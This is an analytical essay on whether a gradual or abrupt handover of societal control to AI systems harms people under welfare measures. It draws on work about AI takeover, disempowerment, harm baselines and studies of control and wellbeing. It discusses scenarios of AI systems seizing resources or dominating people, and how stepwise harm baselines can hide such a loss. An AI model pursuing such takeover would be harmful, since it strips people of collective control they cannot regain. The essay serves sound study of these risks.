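# Whether Loss of Human Control Counts as Harm under Welfare-Based Measures

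## What people could lose, and an example for testing the measures

In writing on AI risk, "loss of control" means that AI systems take over decisions that people used to make, and people can no longer steer or reverse those decisions. A welfare measure is a rule that scores how well people's lives go. When a loss of control ends in famine or mass death, any welfare measure will show a harm. It is much less clear whether people are harmed when AI systems run the economy, the state and the culture well enough that people are healthy, comfortable and content, but have no say in where their society is going. The answer depends on what the measure counts, what situation it uses for comparison, whose lives it includes and how long a period it covers.

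The worry about losing control to computers dates back to at least 1970. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that ran in Life magazine (Turi, Engadget), reported AI experts' prediction that economic planners would gradually delegate nearly complete control of the national economy to computers, and that generals and diplomats might also hand over control. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Darrach that automation could free billions of people to spend their time more or less as they pleased. But he also said of the computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," because he thought that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance.

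Minsky meant this as a warning, though "lucky" is not entirely ironic. A well-kept pet eats regularly, gets medical care and often seems happy. But it does not choose its home or owner, and it has no say in how the household runs. Would a person in that position be badly off, and if so, in what respect? The image combines several losses, and a measure that detects one may miss the others.

### Being in control

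Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the literature on losing control never defines control. They consider people to be in control if they can set themselves goals within plausible reach and then reliably achieve them, provided that the result was not "a foregone conclusion". They define a goal as a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states.

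Each qualification rules something out. Nobody can travel faster than light, so being unable to do so is not a loss of control. A lottery winner reaches a goal by luck and not reliably, so winning is not control. The sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does, so a person who wants it to rise gets their wish without controlling anything. Similarly, if AI systems brought everyone food, medicine and entertainment, and would bring the same things whatever anyone chose, people would get what they want without controlling it.

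Under this definition, control depends on whether people can set goals and change them later, whether they or their tools can keep sensing, deciding and acting as things change, whether they have enough capacity to overcome obstacles, and whether the parts of the system they rely on do not work against their aims. A failure in any one of these can be enough to lose control. People do not have to do everything themselves, or even direct every AI system. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Someone who asks an AI system to plan a journey, and could have asked for a different one and got it, has set a goal and reached it.

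Control is also relative to who holds it and at what level. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who steals the truck and the parcels, so that the driver, not the company, is in control. They apply the same reasoning to individuals, to organised groups such as firms and governments, and to humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central authority or official list of aims, so they treat its control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Control can therefore rise at one level while it falls at another. For example, each person might gain excellent tools for private projects while people together lose all control over the direction of their society.

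None of this makes a loss of control harmful by definition. As Chin and colleagues observe, a broken thermostat does not mean that the occupants freeze, and a comatose person "does not automatically suffer harm" despite being unable to set goals. The coma is an odd example, because most people would regard ten years in a coma as terrible for the patient, even with no pain and excellent care. They would be comparing those years with the life the patient could otherwise have had, whereas Chin and colleagues seem to mean some further injury caused by the lack of control. Both are ordinary uses of the word "harm", and much of the disagreement about well-treated but powerless people comes from switching between them.

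### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

People might lose their power to get what they aim for or to shape what happens. The broader word for this loss is "disempowerment". *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three forms of it, starting from the difference between power over someone (being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not) and power to do things.

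Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power, whether or not the other uses it. The definition includes "illegitimate" because much power over people is harmless. In an example Bales borrows, an honourable basketball coach sets the training and assigns the positions with the team's consent and for the team's good. The coach has power over the players but does not dominate them. AI systems that controlled the armed forces and the economy, and could make people obey without having to consider their interests, plausibly would dominate them, even if the systems never gave an order. Bales does not settle exactly what makes power illegitimate, but he considers it a plausible factor that the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

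Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life of one's own, which includes being able to find food and shelter, make friends, and do something meaningful with one's days. Bales's main example is an AI system that pursues an unlimited goal and takes so many resources that people are left without what they need. The system could do this without giving anyone orders.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" more broadly than losing the vote, to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator who decides everything by whim disenfranchises nobody in this sense, because a human is still making the decisions. In Bales's clearest example, people keep the Earth and run it well, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Life on Earth may be excellent, but people have no say in almost everything that happens.

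Bales admits that some readers will refuse to call the galaxy case disempowerment, because people in it can still create a flourishing civilisation. He thinks the dispute about the word is hard to separate from the one about value, because the worse the situation seems, the more natural it is to use the word. That seems right, and it is a reason not to settle the question of value by deciding whether the word applies.

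The three forms can occur separately. In the galaxy case, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. An AI system that grew rich and hired people would have power over them, but Bales notes that the jobs might increase their ability to live well. He also mentions a case that fits none of his definitions neatly, in which people still make the decisions but AI systems influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want.

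Bales mostly leaves open how bad each form is, though he remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from a democracy's. In a footnote, he leans toward counting power as domination even when it happens to benefit the people under it, if its holder does not use it for their benefit. He speaks there of a "harm" to weigh against the benefits. He does not argue for this view, and someone who holds that only experiences matter to welfare would reject it.

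### Losing influence while staying rich

Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which firms, governments and audiences each find it advantageous to replace people with AI systems, and humans lose influence without anyone planning it. They distinguish two outcomes, and this distinction matters more for welfare measures than how quickly humans lose influence.

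In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but lose influence. The economic version concerns the influence people now have as workers and consumers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI systems do the work, labour's share falls towards zero. People may still live comfortably on investments, state benefits or a universal basic income, but a growing part of economic activity is unrelated to them, and they lose the power to direct the economy's resources to ends they choose.

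Kulveit and colleagues describe similar scenarios for culture and government. They compare the future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools, wider audiences and stronger links between communities than before, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish beside a much larger culture made by machines. They call this "not obviously bad in and of itself", though they fear that people would be less able to correct harmful trends. In government, citizens might enjoy less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. They would still vote, but AI systems would draft laws, advise politicians and carry out policies, and the votes would change little.

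In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy around them is wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or producers might stop making the goods that people depend on because other customers pay more. The boundary between absolute and relative disempowerment is not perfectly clear. Under the absolute heading, Kulveit and colleagues also compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but no understanding of the system that provides them. Since such cattle have their basic needs met, at least for a while, the comparison illustrates total dependence better than deprivation and is close to the relative case.

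Absolute disempowerment is a form of incapacitation if the threshold is set at basic needs, and it is then easy to classify as a harm under welfare measures. People who cannot afford food are unhappy, do not get what they want and have few real opportunities. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify because the usual signs of harm are missing, so whether it counts as a harm depends on what a measure's designers included.

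### Four families of measure

Economists and philosophers have proposed many welfare measures, and most of them belong to one of four families:

- **Felt wellbeing** covers people's moods and feelings, or their own rating of their lives, as they report them.
- **Preference satisfaction** is the degree to which the world is as a person wants it to be, whether or not the person knows it.
- **Objective lists** name several things, such as friendship or autonomy, that are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.
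- **Capability** measures look at a person's real opportunities to do or be things they have reason to value.

### An invented example

A small numerical example makes the families of measures easier to compare. Its figures are invented and are not evidence of what AI will do.

| | Today | Control kept | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| People's share in collective decisions (0 to 10) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
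| Personal goals within each person's reach | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Collective arrangements people can jointly bring about | 16 | 16 | 1 |

In the column "control kept", AI has made people better off and enabled each of them to do more, and they still make as many decisions together as they do now. In "handover", collective decisions have passed from people to AI systems, either gradually or all at once. The systems govern so well that people rate their lives even higher than in "control kept".

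The share in collective decisions runs from 0, where people settle no questions about their society's direction, to 10, where they settle all of them. Today's value is only 5 because markets, inherited institutions and accident already determine much of that direction. Chin and colleagues report that some writers go further and argue that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Anyone who agrees would put a lower number in the first column, and the fall to 0 would be smaller.

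Personal goals are things that a person could decide to do and then reliably do, such as learning a trade or moving to another city. Collective arrangements are ways of organising a society that people could choose and put in place together. The 1 in the handover column stands for whatever arrangement the AI systems maintain. That arrangement will exist regardless of what people do, so it is a foregone conclusion by Chin and colleagues' definition. People therefore have no collective control after the handover, even though each person has 256 personal goals, four times as many as today.

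In Bales's terms, people in the handover column are fully disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The table has no row for legitimacy, so it doesn't show whether they are also under domination. That would depend largely on whether they agreed to the handover and whether anything obliges the systems to respond to their interests.

The example assumes that life satisfaction stays at 8 after the handover. This may be unrealistic, since institutions that no longer need people might stop serving them. The assumption is deliberate, because if lives went badly after the handover, every measure would show a harm and the example couldn't show how the measures differ. The handover scores higher than both other columns on life satisfaction and personal goals, but lower than both on the two collective rows.

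The bottom row also bears on Minsky's fear that people might never get control back. Taking decisions back from AI systems would itself be a collective arrangement, and one that people cannot bring about after the handover. They would keep rating their lives at 8 out of 10 until they came to regret the change, and even if everyone then agreed to reverse it, they could not.

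## How a welfare score becomes a finding of harm

In the invented example, people rate their lives at 8 out of 10 after the handover. To tell whether the handover harmed them, we have to compare that score with a score from another situation, called the baseline. The 8 alone is not enough, because they may have fallen from 9. A low score doesn't establish harm either, since someone at 3 may have risen from 1.

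The example includes one baseline for how things were before ("today") and another for how they could have gone instead ("control kept"). Philosophers have based rival accounts of harm on these two kinds of comparison.

### Before and after, with and without

According to the most widely held view, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares the person's actual situation with their situation in the closest possible world where the event does not occur, roughly the world that otherwise differs least from ours.

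The rival view compares a person's condition after an event with their condition before it. A burglary victim owns less than the day before, which seems enough to make the burglary a harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the philosopher Matthew Hanser's version, in which a person suffers harm by losing some quantity of a basic good. Hanser adds a second level of harm for people who are prevented from gaining such a good. *What it means for an event to harm* also argues for a historical baseline, on the assumption that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false.

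The two views mostly agree when nothing else is changing, but they can disagree when lives were going to get better or worse anyway. A drug that slows a wasting disease leaves patients worse off than they were last year, but better off than they would have been without it. AI would probably change many things at once, so the choice of view matters more for loss of human control than for a burglary.

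Suppose life satisfaction is 6 today, would be 7 if humans kept control, and would be 8 if they handed it over. By this measure, the handover does no harm compared with either today or keeping control. If keeping control would instead have raised life satisfaction to 9, the handover does a harm of 1 compared with keeping control, but still no harm compared with today.

Richens and colleagues object that a loss by itself does not identify its cause. A before-and-after comparison treats a patient killed by a doctor like one killed by the disease. Similarly, if life satisfaction fell because of a drought during a handover of control to AI systems, the comparison would show a loss but not whether the systems contributed to it.

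Hanser's version does have an advantage here, because it assesses each good separately. If a share in collective decisions is a basic good, its fall from 5 to 0 is a harm with respect to that good, however well the rest of life goes. The counterfactual account assesses overall welfare, so a large enough gain in comfort can cancel the loss.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists five serious objections to the account. Two of them, pre-emption and failure to benefit, are especially relevant to a handover.

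Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces a loss before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a standard case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball, which would have killed him anyway, hits his body. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

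Competition over AI could easily produce such cases. Suppose a firm gives AI systems control of a power grid just before a rival would have done so, and that having a say over the grid counts towards people's welfare. People would have lost that say either way, so on the simple account the first firm did not harm them. Neither did the rival, since it did nothing. If every firm is in this position, then on this account people can lose all their influence without anyone having harmed them.

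Beckers and colleagues respond with a more refined test of causation, which allows one to hold some facts as they actually were while changing the event in question. If one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, if one holds fixed that the rival never took over the grid, the first firm's decision caused the loss.

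Richens and colleagues think this test finds too many harms. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier dies whatever the officer does. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. A regulator who failed to block a handover that would have gone ahead by another route could also count as having caused harm.

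They solve this by choosing which causal paths to include, and they show why the choice matters with two cases that have the same causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. They disregard the prevented theft and find a harm of $1, but they count the prevented torture and find no harm, because preventing it was the reason for the shot. A firm that took over the grid to keep it from a reckless rival would compare itself to the shooter. The causal diagram is the same in both cases, so evaluating that comparison requires judging why the firm acted and whether the threat was real.

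Failure to benefit raises the opposite problem, because the account finds harm where there seems to be none. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Klocksiem, in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), treats such cases as one of the most serious challenges to the account. They also cast doubt on the harm of 1 in the example. If keeping control would have led to a score of 9, someone could reply that the handover merely failed to provide an extra point that nobody was owed.

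### A formula for the amount of harm

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a number. One first chooses a default, which is the action to compare with the one actually taken, such as giving a patient no treatment. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned. Then:

harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

The formula uses an expected value because nobody can observe what the default would have led to. It averages over the outcomes the default might have produced, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. Where the default would have turned out worse, the harm is zero, not negative. Benefit has the mirror-image formula, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

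Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 does no harm, because it kills nobody. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. It also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments.

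Average welfare can rise even when some people are harmed. The finding that the handover does no harm on life satisfaction is based on the assumption that everyone moves from 6 to 8. If four-fifths of people rose from 6 to 9 and the other fifth fell from 6 to 4, the average would still be 8. Compared with today, the expected benefit would be 2.4 and the expected harm 0.4.

Whether that harm should count for more than an equal benefit is a separate decision. Richens and colleagues add a harm-aversion parameter, λ, which makes each unit of harm count 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. In the divided population, the handover still scores higher than the present arrangement if λ is below 5. A modest aversion can change a choice considerably when the last bit of benefit brings much of the harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, lowering the dose from the most effective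 level could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the effect on symptoms by 2 per cent.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts this approach to define the harm that an AI system itself expects from a decision, measured against a baseline decision.

### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues treat the default as an action that anyone assessing harm must specify, much as a medical researcher must specify what the control group receives. When a doctor fails to give a standard treatment, the natural default is giving it. For a passer-by with no duty to the patient, the natural default is doing nothing, so walking on does no harm.

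Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility, a level of welfare below which an outcome can count as a harm. This level need not result from any particular action. In their example, a waiter gets no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, the default includes a tip, so the customer harms the waiter. The default does not include a tip in European countries where nobody expects one. Similarly, going without new golf clubs could be a harm to Robin if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season.

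A second condition keeps the default from demanding the impossible. The action must have caused the outcome in place of a better one that some alternative would have brought about. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), combines the two conditions in a formula:

harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

If there are several alternatives, the measure uses the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, but the customer has only $5 and no way to get more. Leaving $5 does the waiter no harm, while leaving $1 does $4 of harm.

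The two approaches can give different results for the same handover, in which people's life satisfaction is 8:

| Comparison | Score to compare with 8 | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: things stay as they are today | 6 | 0 |
| Default action: control kept, reaching 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Default action: control kept, reaching 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Default utility of 7; control kept would reach 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Default utility of 10; control kept would reach 9 | 9 | 1 |

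The third and fourth rows describe the same facts but differ on whether people had a claim to the 9 they could have had. That is a moral question, and we can't settle it by surveying life satisfaction. Some writers go further and use the best future humanity could reach as the baseline, which makes far more outcomes count as harms.

Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action, because an agent who performs the default can then never do harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, the harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the comparison in such a case should be with no treatment. But *Quantifying Harm* points out that if no treatment is always the default, a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm. Similarly, if handing decisions to AI systems became standard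 practice and that were the default, no further handover could do harm. If the default were today's situation instead, withholding a cure that AI could provide would not count as harm either.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse collision. The manufacturer has programmed only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and the fence is better. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both. With that option included, the car strictly harms Bob, meaning that the alternative would not have been even worse for him. Comparing a handover only with a world without AI similarly leaves out the option in which people have AI and stay in control. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes that only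 relevant alternatives should count. That seems right, but people who stand to gain from a handover will have their own view of which alternatives are relevant.

### Ten small steps

A gradual handover consists of many decisions, each of which may look too small to matter. To see whether gradualness itself can hide a harm, suppose the handover happens in ten equal steps. Each step raises life satisfaction by 0.2 and lowers people's share in collective decisions by 0.5. The welfare score weights satisfaction at 0.7 and the share at 0.3. The 0.3 is an assumption about how much having a say contributes to a good life.

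| | Satisfaction | Share in decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.70 |
| After step 1 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 5.69 |
| After step 5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 5.65 |
| After step 10 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 5.60 |

Each step gains 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from satisfaction and loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 from the share, a net loss of 0.01. Ten steps lose 0.1, the same as a single jump. A gradual change alone therefore doesn't hide the loss, provided someone keeps adding up the changes. The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. Keeping human control would score 6.4 on this measure, so the loss relative to that baseline is 0.8, eight times the loss relative to today.

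A reporting threshold can hide the loss, because an agency that ignores any change smaller than 0.05 will ignore all ten steps. *Quantifying Harm* makes reasonable use of such a margin, replacing the single default with an interval in which outcomes are neither harms nor benefits. For example, a birthday present that costs roughly what was expected neither harms nor benefits the recipient. If the interval stays fixed at 0.05 either side of today's score, people fall below it at the sixth step, and by the tenth the measured harm is 0.05. But if the agency re-centres the interval on the latest score after every step, the measured harm is always zero.

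Resetting the baseline can have this effect even without a threshold. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take a medicine that controls a disease without curing it, giving a utility of 0.5, compared with 1 for full health. If the patient expects full health, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 compared with a successful operation. If the patient has become used to the medicine, 0.5 is a reasonable default according to the paper, and the harm falls to 0. This makes sense for a patient deciding whether to risk surgery. But if the baseline were reset after each step of a society's handover of control, each loss would become part of the new default and stop counting as harm.

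Some technical work on AI also compares one step at a time. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm at each time step by comparing the outcome of one action with that of another. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses a baseline in which the system does nothing from the current step onwards, and acknowledges that the system then incurs no penalty for side effects that would also occur if it did nothing. If earlier steps had started a handover of control that would continue by itself, the baseline would already include the loss of control, so later steps would incur no penalty for it.

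Step-by-step comparison is riskier still if it counts how many people gain or lose and ignores how much. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a tuberculosis example in *Counterfactual Harm*. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore make both switches. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the comparisons form a cycle. A society that approved each step of a handover by counting winners and losers could likewise leave most people worse off than before the handover began. Sawant and Stensrud avoid the cycle by comparing expected utilities on one fixed scale. The formula of Richens and colleagues also avoids it if harm and benefit have equal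 weight, because it then ranks options by expected utility.

A step can also close off later choices. Suppose that losing the last of one's say matters more than losing the first part, so the score uses the square root of five times the share. The share still counts as 5 today and 0 after the handover, so the total loss is still 0.1. But now the first seven steps raise the score by about 0.30, and the last three lower it by about 0.40. People who could stop after the seventh step would have a higher score than they do today.

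Suppose the seventh step also reduces the collective arrangements within people's reach from 16 to 1, so that they can no longer stop. The step appears to bring a gain of about 0.01 over the sixth. But it makes the last three steps unavoidable, and people end up about 0.39 lower than if they had stopped at the sixth. Under the counterfactual account, this loss can count as a harm of the seventh step, as long as the comparison covers everything that follows from it. To identify the harm before the step, someone would have to know that the step was irreversible, or at least estimate how likely that was.

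## Measures of how people feel

Researchers measure felt wellbeing in two main ways. They record people's moods and emotions as they happen or soon afterwards, for example by prompting them by phone at random moments to report how they feel. They also ask people to judge their lives as a whole.

The Gallup World Poll, which typically interviews about 1,000 people a year in each country, covers both how people rate their lives and what emotions they feel. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, describes the questions. Respondents imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and choose the step they are on. They also say whether they felt certain emotions, such as enjoyment or worry, during much of the previous day.

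The life satisfaction row in the invented example works like the ladder, and the handover scores best on it. On this kind of measure, losing control is a harm only if it makes people feel worse, so the fall in people's share of collective decisions does not count as a harm in itself.

The two kinds of question can produce different results. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, life evaluations rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41, yet negative emotions became more common in every region. Helliwell and colleagues also analysed 2,365 annual national averages from 155 countries to see which factors are associated with each measure. One of their six factors is the share of people who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. With the other factors equal, a country where everyone was satisfied with this freedom would score 1.55 points higher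 on the ladder than one where nobody was. Positive emotions, measured from 0 to 1, would be 0.39 higher, which is a larger share of their scale. By contrast, people in richer countries rate their lives higher but do not report more positive emotions.

This difference could affect whether a handover of control to AI counts as harm. Suppose AI doubled incomes while the share of people satisfied with their freedom fell by 13 percentage points. On these figures, the income gain would raise the ladder score by about 0.2 points, and the loss of freedom would lower it by about the same amount. Positive emotions would fall by about 0.05, because the higher incomes would not offset the loss of freedom. This calculation treats associations between countries as causal effects, and Helliwell and colleagues warn that being happy may make people feel freer.

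### Choice in nursing homes

Experiments that change how much control people have give better evidence of causation. The best-known one, reported in Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), took place in a Connecticut nursing home. Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned one treatment to each. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, and they got choices to make and a plant to look after. On the other, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. The second floor resembles the handover on a small scale, because its residents had plants and received care but didn't make the decisions.

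Three weeks later, 48 per cent of the residents with more responsibility said they felt happier than before, compared with 25 per cent on the other floor. They were also more alert and active. But the study was small, with 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent, according to the World Database of Happiness. Each treatment was also given to only one floor, so a kinder nurse on one of them could have produced some of the difference. The residents also heard a speech about their responsibility, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having choices from the effect of believing that one has them.

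When the researchers returned after 18 months, nurses' ratings and health records suggested that the benefits had lasted. Seven of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten in groups of that size.

Another experiment comes closer to a handover, which takes away control that people already have. The psychologist Richard Schulz (1976) arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home. Some residents chose the timing and length of the visits, some only knew the schedule in advance, some got visits at random and some got none. Those who chose the visits or could predict them did better than the rest. Schulz and Hanusa (1978), in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions*, checked on the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the study. The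 residents who had benefited declined sharply once the study ended, while the others stayed stable.

Giving people control and then removing it may therefore be worse for them than never giving it. However, these residents lost their visitors as well as their control over the visits. Residents who only knew the schedule also improved and then declined in much the same way as those who set it, so predictability may have mattered more than control. AI systems that governed well might be very predictable.

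### Votes in Swiss cantons

Swiss data offer evidence about collective control, as distinct from personal control such as choosing when a visitor comes. Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can propose or block laws by popular vote. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored each canton's rights from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of 6,134 residents in 1992, adjusting for income, employment, age and other personal differences.

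Each extra point of democratic rights was associated with 0.116 more points of life satisfaction. That makes a difference of about 0.46 points between Geneva, which had the weakest rights (1.75), and Basel-Landschaft, which had the strongest (5.69). Unemployed people scored 1.57 points lower than employed people. So even if the whole association is causal, moving from the strongest rights to the weakest would lower satisfaction by less than a third of that gap, and would cancel less than half of the handover's one-point lead over keeping control.

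Frey and Stutzer suggest two reasons for the association. Politicians may follow voters' wishes more closely, and people may get satisfaction from taking part whatever the result, which economists call procedural utility. The second reason matters for a handover, because AI systems might deliver the policies people want but could not replace the satisfaction of having decided on them. To separate the two, Frey and Stutzer compared Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same policies but generally cannot vote. An extra point of rights raised the share of people completely satisfied by 3.4 percentage points among citizens and 1.0 among foreigners. They concluded that about two-thirds of the benefit came from taking part. That conclusion is shaky, because the difference between the two groups was not significant even at the 10 per cent level.

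The main finding has also held up poorly. German-speaking cantons tend to have stronger democratic rights, and German speakers in Switzerland tend to report higher life satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer still found an effect after controlling for each canton's majority language. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and controlled more carefully for language and religion. They found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction, and no effect within language groups.

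Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) reached a similar result in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, using a 2006 survey of 5,565 residents. None of their 12 models with cultural and economic controls showed a substantive benefit for life satisfaction. But people in cantons with frequent votes were more satisfied with how democracy works. An increase from one ballot a year to 12 was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with democracy, however, correlated only weakly (0.09) with life satisfaction. People may therefore notice and appreciate having a say without rating their lives much higher for it, in which case a life satisfaction survey would largely miss the loss of that say.

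The Swiss evidence for direct democracy's link to life satisfaction now looks weak, although *Institutions and Life Satisfaction* (Berggren and Bjornskov, 2020), a literature review, still lists direct democracy among the institutions linked to it. The Swiss evidence also covers a narrow range, since even people in Geneva elect their government and can force referendums. No canton comes near the 0 in the handover column, so we can't assume that losing all say would have as small an effect.

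### Feeling free and being free

The freedom question in the World Happiness Report measures people's satisfaction with their own choices, so it does not fill this gap. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) gives a median of 82 per cent satisfied across 138 countries in 2025, up from 71 per cent two decades earlier. Over the same period, Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, recorded a steady decline in freedom around the world.

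Individual countries show the same mismatch. More than 90 per cent of people in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain say they are satisfied with their freedom, although Freedom House gives these countries very low scores. Only 48 per cent say so in Greece, which Freedom House rates highly. Gallup attributes part of the mismatch to the difference between day-to-day freedom and political rights, and adds that people in restrictive countries may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. Satisfaction with freedom is also associated with feeling comfortable about household finances.

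Control can be personal or collective, and people can be right or wrong about how much they have. After the handover in the invented example, people have gained personal control but lost collective control. If asked whether they are free to choose what they do with their lives, they would probably say yes, and they would be right. The question would not prompt them to mention the collective choices they had lost. A researcher who applied the World Happiness Report's figures to the handover might even predict that life satisfaction would rise because people felt freer.

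Most of the evidence linking control to felt wellbeing concerns personal control that people know they have. It gives some reason to expect people to be unhappy if AI systems start making their everyday choices for them, but it is little help in predicting the effects of a disenfranchisement that nobody notices.

### AI use and the sense of control

Recent research on AI mostly concerns personal control too. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) uses diaries and interviews collected between April and June 2025, in which participants linked their growing use of AI to greater control over their lives. A woman in Singapore said that AI had improved her communication at work, which was speeding up her career and giving her more "freedom". These are people's own accounts of tools they chose to use, and one would also expect such accounts on the way to the handover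 column, where each person can do more.

Workers are less sure about systems that might make decisions for them. In interviews for *AI in the Workplace* (2026), most service workers expected to keep their autonomy, but half the healthcare workers expected to lose some of it to AI. One of them thought the loss would free up time for other things. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, cites a finding that the same AI system helps workers who feel they control decisions and burdens those who don't. If that is right, an employer could reduce the burden by giving workers more control or merely by making them feel they had it.

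People's sense of control may not closely match how much control they actually have. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), about 380 people wrote about gratitude with an AI system that either co-wrote the text or provided scaffolding for their own writing. The type of support did not significantly affect how much control they felt they had. It did affect how much ownership of the text they credited themselves with, but accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

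AI can also make people feel worse for reasons unconnected with control. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companion chatbots to lower wellbeing, which it attributes to users spending less time with other people. A review, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), reports that across 137 countries, those with more AI investment have lower subjective wellbeing, and suggests that worries about jobs, income and privacy are among the likely reasons. It also notes that little research follows people over time. Without such research, we can't tell whether an early sense of control fades or people get used to losing it.

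### Getting used to it

People often adapt to changes in their lives, so a gain or loss affects their feelings less over time. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with similar people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0, which is far higher than many readers would have guessed for the victims.

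If people adapted fully to losing control, only the transition could count as a harm on a measure of feelings. Suppose life satisfaction fell from 6 to 5 for three years after the handover and then settled at 8. People would lose three point-years compared with today and make them up in the next year and a half. Survey results would show a harm over the first three years but a large benefit over a decade.

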